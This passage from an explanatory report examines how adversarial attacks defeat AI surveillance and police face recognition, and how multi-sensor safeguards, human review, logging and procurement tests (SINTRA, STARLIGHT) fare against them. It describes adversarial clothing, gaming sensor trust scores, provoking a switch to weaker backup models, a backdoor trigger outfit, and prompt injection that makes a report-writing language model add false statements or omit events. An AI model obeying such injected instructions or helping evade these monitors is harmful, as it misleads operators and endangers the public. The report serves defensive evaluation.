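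COMPROMIS, a French research project on protecting images, sound and the AI systems that analyse them, found a similar problem in defences that behave randomly. Audigier, Bas and colleagues (2026) report in *Research activities in Integrity* that standard attacks make these defences look better than they are. Suppose a system picks one of three networks at random for each picture. An attack that follows the average slope of all three may fool none of them, because their slopes partly cancel out, even if a different change to the picture would fool two. The project's new attack, LCA, found such changes where existing methods had failed.

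This affects any supplier who adds some randomness to a model and reports that a standard attack no longer works, but not the certificates from randomised smoothing, which hold however clever the attack is.

Face searches look for the stored template closest to a new one. The COMPROMIS project also studied how much an attacker has to change an item to alter its place in this kind of nearest-neighbour search. The necessary change is smaller when the data vary in more independent ways around the query, and experiments on six large datasets largely agreed with the theory. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the search itself, and training the network on attacked pictures would not necessarily remove it. However, the theory concerns changes to the templates, and a person in front of a camera can change a template only by changing their appearance.

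### Standard pictures and security cameras

The defences with the best-documented results are the ones whose tests least resemble police work.

| Defence | Main test material | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | None |
| Randomised smoothing | CIFAR-10, ImageNet | Small changes to the whole picture |
| PatchCleanser | Six standard image sets | Patches up to an assumed size |
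| MMCert | Driving scenes, emotion recognition | A limited number of altered elements in each input |
| GuardAI's defences | Vehicle and drone perception | None |
| Liveness and morph detectors | Faces, including official tests | None |

Only the defences in the last row, which NIST and the Department of Homeland Security tested, have results on a public-security task.

GuardAI and COMPROMIS are moving towards tests that are somewhat closer to real camera use. Pikoulis and colleagues study adversarial patches in aerial pictures and software that tries to remove an attack from a picture before the main model processes it. They describe the work as initial baselines, with more realistic trials to follow. Such software needs especially careful adaptive tests, because two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined worked in a similar way and neither fully withstood attack. COMPROMIS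 has built a benchmark to compare attacks on object detectors, measure how well the attacks transfer between detector designs and use them to find the most effective form of adversarial training.

Dela Cruz and colleagues describe the defences for surveillance as fragmented. A defence that works for one kind of patch or sensor often fails with another camera or at another distance, and many apparent improvements disappear under more realistic test conditions. They recommend combining several partial defences and testing the whole system.

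A supplier could start by repeating Zhu and colleagues' clothing experiment with an adversarially trained detector and a new pattern designed against that detector. Reusing the old pattern would test only whether the defence stops an attack made for a different model.

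## Safeguards in the system around the model

When an attack defeats a detector, other parts of the security system may still stop the attacker. A second sensor may notice the intruder, or a guard may question a strange alert. SINTRA, a European research project, has designed such safeguards for ports, airports and fenced perimeters. SINTRA's *2025-H1 Project Progress report* (2025) puts the project's cost at €19.6 million and its end date at 30 November 2026. ITEA (2025), the research programme that funds such projects, describes a field lab in the Dutch port of Moerdijk that collects data on theft, vandalism, violence and pollution.

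SINTRA's *Adversarial attack prevention and mitigation report* (2026) explains how the safeguards should work against poisoning, evasion and backdoors. It gives only designs and reports no attack success rate, miss rate or false-alarm rate for any of them, so its statements that a safeguard "prevents" an attack are predictions.

### Waiting for several frames

SINTRA's video software needs evidence from more than one frame before it raises an alarm. The fire detector must find flames or smoke in at least N of the last M frames (the report doesn't give the numbers). The fall detector measures torso angle and hip speed, and the signs of a fall must last for a minimum time. The luggage detector links each bag to an owner and waits until the two have been apart for long enough.

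These rules make it harder to cause a false alarm by tampering with a video feed for a frame or two. SINTRA expects them to hinder evasion as well, because the attacker has to keep the attack going. But someone in adversarial clothing keeps the attack going just by wearing it, and waiting for several frames can make evasion easier.

Suppose a detector finds an ordinary person in 90% of frames and a person in adversarial clothing in 20%, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues measured for their most effective clothing. Suppose also that it falsely detects a person in 1% of frames and that all frames are independent.

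| Rule | Ordinary person | Adversarial clothing | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on any of 10 frames | nearly 100% | 89% | 9.6% |
| Alarm on at least 6 of 10 | 99.8% | 0.6% | 2 in 10 billion |

The stricter rule practically eliminates false alarms and still catches ordinary intruders, but it misses the person in adversarial clothing more than 99% of the time. Real frames are not independent, and an intruder who stays longer gives the system more chances to detect them. A site could reasonably use both rules, the strict one for alarms and the loose one for events that a guard reviews later.

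The luggage detector also depends on ByteTrack, the tracker that Long and colleagues disrupted with printed patches. If the tracker swaps the owner's identity number with a passer-by's, the software may record the owner as still next to the bag.

### A second view and other kinds of sensor

SINTRA's design for the Port of Kemi in Finland has two cameras watching the same fence from different viewpoints. The software uses the cameras' known positions to place each detection on a shared map of the ground, and merges detections at the same spot into one event. It compares people's appearance only to break ties, which is sensible because attackers can change their appearance much more easily than their position.

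Other sensors cover the same fence. The table gives the attack that each one hinders and an example of what could still defeat it.

| Added sensor | Attack it hinders | What still defeats it in principle |
|---|---|---|
| Second camera | A patch that faces only one way | Clothing that works from every side |
| Vibration sensor | Any visual camouflage | Entry without touching the fence, such as through an open gate |
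| Microphone | Any visual camouflage | Quiet movement, or noise that covers it |
| Millimetre-wave radar | Printed patterns, and hiding in fog or smoke | A reflection too weak to pass the software's filter |

The radar filter is meant to remove ghost reflections produced by metal containers and cranes. The software groups reflections by features such as position, speed and strength, and discards those that don't look like a person. It could also discard a real person's reflection if that reflection is unusually weak.

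A second input provides an independent check only if it comes from a separate measurement. SINTRA is evaluating AVadCLIP, a method that can fill in a missing sound channel from the video. This keeps software that expects both inputs running after someone sabotages a microphone. However, the filled-in sound is not an independent check on the video, because a pattern that misleads the video model may also distort the sound calculated from it.

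SINTRA's *Robust and resilience of AI systems report* (2026) acknowledges that testing against coordinated attacks on several sensors lags behind detector development. It cites good results for some detectors, such as an AUC of 0.88 for VadCLIP on a standard set of surveillance videos, but that test did not include attacks on the software. SINTRA also uses MMCert, whose certificate covers only a limited number of altered pixels.

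### Two sensors in numbers

Suppose that an attack defeats each of two sensors 60% of the time. If the failures are independent, it defeats both

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

or 36% of the time. If the failures always coincide, as they can at checkpoints with identical cameras, it defeats both 60% of the time. In between, the chance of a joint failure is

p² + ρ·p(1 − p) = 0.36 + 0.24ρ

where p is the chance of defeating one sensor and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the failures. A correlation of 0.5 gives 48%. The chance can also fall below 36%, to as little as 20%, if the attacks that work on one sensor tend to fail on the other. RAND also considered combined sensors harder to fool, but a buyer needs the joint failure rate, which nobody can calculate from two separate tests.

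These figures assume that either sensor can raise the alarm alone. Suppose each sensor also gives a false alarm in 2% of hours, independently of the other. A 30-day month has 720 hours.

| Alarm rule | Attack succeeds, independent failures | Attack succeeds, coinciding failures | Hours with a false alarm per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor only | 60% | 60% | 14 |
| Either sensor | 36% | 60% | 29 |
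| Both sensors required | 84% | 60% | 0.3 |

Alarming on either sensor roughly doubles the false alarms. With five such sensors, the guards would have about 69 hours a month with at least one. Requiring both sensors makes false alarms rare, but an attacker then has to defeat only one of them. (Strong wind can shake a fence and move branches in front of a camera at the same time, so false alarms are not really independent either.)

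One compromise is to have a guard check the video briefly when any one sensor triggers, but require two sensors for a full response. This works only if the guard takes the brief checks seriously, which is harder after many false alarms.

### Trust scores and official records

SINTRA's platform gives each sensor a trust score. If a camera repeats the same frame, a microphone goes silent or an approach sensor replays an old signal, that sensor's score drops and the software isolates or ignores its data. This hinders attackers who tamper with the equipment. It doesn't protect against adversarial clothing, because the camera that films the wearer is working normally.

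An attacker could also lower the score of a working sensor. If someone makes a vibration sensor look faulty, perhaps by shaking the fence at intervals for a week, the software may start to ignore it. Comparing sensors carries a similar risk. SINTRA describes a camera that detects an intruder while the radar and the vibration sensors detect nothing, which leads to an investigation of the camera. If an attack has fooled two cameras and only the radar is right, the radar is the sensor that disagrees. When sensors disagree, it is safer to send someone to look before lowering any sensor's score.

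Another safeguard compares what the cameras observe with the site's records. The software raises an alert if a truck leaves a sector of the harbour without an authorisation in the database. SINTRA presents this as protection against insiders who edit the database to make a theft look legitimate. But an insider who adds a convincing authorisation would not trigger an alert. The check catches thefts where the authorisation is missing or has a wrong detail, such as the time. To catch a careful forger, the site would need a second record that the insider cannot edit.

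### Reports tied to recorded evidence

SINTRA's harbour platform uses a language model, such as Llama, Qwen or Mistral, to write reports. The model runs on the site's own computers with no connection to outside networks, so a planted instruction cannot make it contact an outside address, as one did in a demonstration by Breitinger and colleagues. Each report has a fixed format, and every statement must point to timestamped detector results and the original recordings.

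Requiring a recording to support each statement makes it harder for prompt injection to add false ones. If a hidden instruction makes the model write that a guard opened the gate, the statement still needs a recording, which a reader can check. The software should also check that the recording supports the statement, because a model can attach a real clip to a false description.

Omissions are harder to catch, because they leave no statement to check against the evidence. In the earlier example of the laptop with 40 deliveries, a summary that listed 34 could link each to the original document and still leave out six. One remedy is to have ordinary software, which does not follow instructions in text, count the recorded events and compare the total with the report. This check would not help if an attack had fooled the detector, because the missed event would be in neither count.

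### How people treat a machine's suggestion

SINTRA calls an informed operator the most effective safeguard against manipulation. Its software leaves authorised staff to make decisions such as closing a gate, and it highlights the part of the picture that caused an alert. If the highlighted part is empty background, the operator has good reason to dismiss the alert.

Human review works only if operators are willing to disagree with the software. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes a 2012 study of fingerprint examiners, who were more likely to declare a wrong match when the computer had placed the print near the top of its list. Researchers call this excessive trust in machines *automation bias*. Training does not reliably prevent it or make people good at comparing strangers' faces. A trained examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams, who was innocent,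 out of hundreds of candidates and later described in detail how his lips and facial hair matched the thief's.

The Washington Post identified 75 US police departments that use face recognition. Forty shared arrest records, and 23 of those had kept enough detail to analyse. Fifteen of the 23 had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. The 23 are not a random sample, so the share among all departments could be higher or lower.

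The newspaper knew of eight wrongful arrests in January 2025. By June 2026 the number was 15, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). The ACLU represents the man, Robert Dillon, whom police accused of trying to lure a child in a town more than 300 miles from his home. A search of number-plate records had found no trace of his car near the scene, and the ACLU says police did not tell the court.

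Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the software gave Dillon a similarity score of 93%. That does not mean there was a 93% chance that he was the suspect, since several people in a large enough database may score that high.

A witness had also picked Dillon's photo from a lineup, but this did not independently confirm the software's match. The software chooses people who resemble the culprit, so its candidate is likely to stand out from the other photos even when innocent. Suppose witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time, and police initially put the probability of guilt at 50%. Being picked raises that probability to 83% if witnesses pick an ordinary innocent suspect one time in six, but only to 57% if they pick an innocent lookalike 60% of the time.

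The ACLU of Minnesota lists three arrests in Detroit in which a false match contaminated the lineup in this way. In St. Louis, detectives searched with a blurry picture of a man in a hood and surgical mask, then steered a witness with a brain injury towards Christopher Gatlin's photo. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor, before prosecutors dropped the charges.

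Corroboration has to come from evidence the face search did not influence, such as fingerprints or a phone's location. Police also have to act on that evidence. In New Jersey, they arrested Nijeer Parks even though DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else.

Written rules have not been enough to prevent arrests based on uncorroborated face recognition matches. Police in Florence, Kentucky, where The Washington Post found four arrests without independent corroboration, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. His complaint says the department's policy already treated matches only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports. The judge did not decide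 whether the detective is liable, but the ruling may give officers a stronger reason to follow the policy.

The local prosecutor told The Washington Post that officers must be free to use common sense. Guariglia (2025) argues instead, in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, that police should not use the technology at all, because they routinely ignore the rule that a match is only a lead. A less drastic option is software that requires officers to enter independent evidence before a match can go into a warrant application, though they could still enter weak evidence.

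None of these reports describes a deliberate attack, but an attacker who forced a false match would face the same checks. Underhill (2026) reports in *AI Facial Recognition Error Jails Tennessee Grandmother for Months* that those checks left Angela Lipps, an innocent woman, in jail for nearly six months, more than 1,200 miles from the crime.

### The people no reviewer sees

Like the checks on plate alerts in Roseville, a review starts only after an alert, so the reviewer never sees anyone whom the software missed. Let m be the share of intruders that the software misses, and w the share of true alerts that the reviewer wrongly dismisses. The miss rate after review is

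m + (1 − m)·w

which is never lower than m. Suppose that an attack makes the software miss 60% of intruders and that the reviewer dismisses 5% of true alerts. The final miss rate is 62%. If the same reviewer rejects 95% of 300 false alerts, only 15 remain. Review can therefore be excellent protection for innocent people and no protection at all against evasion.

Finding silent misses requires a separate search. Watching randomly chosen footage is inefficient when intrusions are rare. If there is one in every 1,000 hours, someone who watches 100 hours has only about a 10% chance of seeing one. Test intrusions by staff are better, because staff know that each one should cause an alarm. If the system detects all of 30 test intrusions, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. With 300, that limit falls to about 1%. Some of the testers should wear adversarial patterns.

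A site with two sensors can also use each one to check the other. Suppose that, over a year, the cameras detect 80 intruders and the radar detects 70, including 56 that the cameras also detected. The radar therefore found 56 of the cameras' 80, or 70%. If it finds the same share of all intruders, there were

70 / 0.7 = 100

in total. The two sensors together found 94, so about six escaped both. This is an underestimate if the sensors tend to miss the same people. Attackers who reliably defeat both add nothing to any of the three counts.

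SINTRA's comparison of sensors would reveal intruders that only one sensor missed, but its report on attacks does not describe any routine search for intruders that every sensor missed.

### Suppliers, training data and attack tests

SINTRA's example of a backdoor is a camera that ignores armed people wearing a neon green sweater and red trousers. Besides insiders, SINTRA lists software libraries, cloud services, pre-trained models and sensor manufacturers as possible routes for an attacker. The project itself uses language models from outside developers, and its fire detector was trained partly on synthetic images from Nano Banana, Google's image generator. Disconnecting a computer from the internet does not remove a backdoor from a model already installed on it.

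A buyer can require the supplier to record where each model and training set came from, who changed it and who approved the change. The buyer can also compare the digital fingerprint of the installed model with that of the tested one. A match proves that nobody has replaced the file since the test, but not that the tested model was clean.

Retraining needs the same controls. SINTRA recommends regular retraining on data from real attacks so that its detectors can adapt to new camouflage, but attackers supply some of that data. If the software labels new footage automatically, a successful evasion could enter the training set as an example of an empty scene, and retraining would make the model worse. People should therefore label suspicious footage, and each new version should have to pass a fixed set of tests kept out of training.

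SINTRA recommends testing models with white-box, black-box, transfer and adaptive attacks, and automating the tests so they can run continuously. Automated tests are useful for digital attacks, but they can't show how a printed pattern will look to a camera with a wet lens at dusk. Testing also matters because the list of defences includes defensive distillation, a training method meant to make gradients less useful to an attacker, which Carlini and Wagner had defeated by 2017.

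The AI Act's duty to resist attacks does not prescribe an attack test, so a police force could make one a condition of purchase. The contract should authorise the testers, define what they may attack and state who receives the results. Testing a copy of the system is safer than testing the one in use at a site.

The force should repeat the test after every update to the model and after changes to the cameras or thresholds, with enough attempts to distinguish a real change from chance. If a pattern succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts on the old version and 20 of 100 on the new one, a difference that large would arise by chance only about one time in 20. At the same rates with only 20 attempts per version (2 and 4 successes), chance could easily explain the difference.

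### Logs and the withdrawal of a model

SINTRA's platform keeps logs that nobody can alter of every step from the sensor's raw data to the final output. It also monitors the models for sudden changes, such as slower responses or a surge in one kind of alert. This monitoring should reveal an attacker who floods the system with false alarms, but it could overlook one who makes the system miss one intruder a month, because that would hardly change the statistics.

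Logs can help detect evasion only if they include detections that scored too low to trigger an alarm. If testers later discover a pattern that defeats the camera, investigators can search the old scores and footage for people who wore it. This requires keeping data about many innocent people, and a police force that must delete the faces of people who did not match cannot search them later. The problem is smaller for cameras on a site fence than for cameras on a shopping street.

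SINTRA plans two automatic responses to a suspected attack, and both could help the attacker. The first raises the confidence required for an alert, which helps against a flood of false alarms but makes evasion easier. The second switches to a backup model, often a simpler program that uses no machine learning. An attacker who knows the backup is weaker could provoke the switch, so the operator should test the backup as thoroughly as the main model.

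A plan for withdrawing a model should name the person who can switch it off at any hour and state how many extra guards the site will then need. Restoring the previous version helps only if that version is older than the compromise. The operator should keep a copy of the withdrawn model for investigators, warn other customers through the supplier, and recheck decisions that relied on the model. For a face matcher, rechecking could mean telling prosecutors which arrests began with a match.

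### STARLIGHT's plans and published results

The EU has also funded work on protecting the AI that police forces use. Its call for proposals, *Secure and resilient Artificial Intelligence technologies, tools and solutions* (CORDIS), covered both new tools for police work and ways to protect them against manipulation and cyberattacks. The winning project, STARLIGHT, began in October 2021 with a budget of €18.8 million, €17.0 million of it from the EU, according to CEA (2021), the French research organisation that coordinated it. The project was planned to last 48 months but ran until 31 January 2026.

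The third of STARLIGHT's five goals was to make sure that police forces can protect their own AI systems, through security built in from the start and better tools and knowledge, according to CORDIS's *Law enforcement to fight AI-related crime with AI solutions*. The launch announcement promised a cybersecurity strategy and effective measures to carry it out.

Halfway through the project, this goal had received less attention than the development of tools. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the work up to March 2024, reports 18 new data tools and more than 130 datasets, 23 of them new. On the weaknesses of AI systems, it reports only "preliminary work" and a basic method that police forces can use to assess their own risks.

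The final summary, CORDIS's *Transparent, ethical AI tools making sense of massive and heterogeneous data*, says STARLIGHT developed or improved more than 70 tools, including one that collects and classifies illegal material from the dark web. It also says police AI must be protected from manipulation, but gives no attack success rate for any of the tools.

The project produced research on the subject. CORDIS's *Sustainable Autonomy and Resilience for LEAs using AI against High priority Threats* lists a survey of surveys of attacks, a framework for analysing the cybersecurity risks of AI components, a paper on protecting classifiers, and an attack-resistant detector of intrusions into computer networks. Another paper, *Explainability versus Security*, examines the unintended consequences of explainable AI in cybersecurity, which is relevant to SINTRA because its operators would rely on such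 explanations. None of the titles refers to testing attacks on a police face matcher or plate reader, and in April 2026 the database listed no public deliverables.

STARLIGHT may have tested its tools against attacks and kept the results confidential. A force that wants to adopt one of the 70 tools should ask the tool's developers which attacks they tried, how often the attacks succeeded and whether anyone has repeated the tests since the last update.
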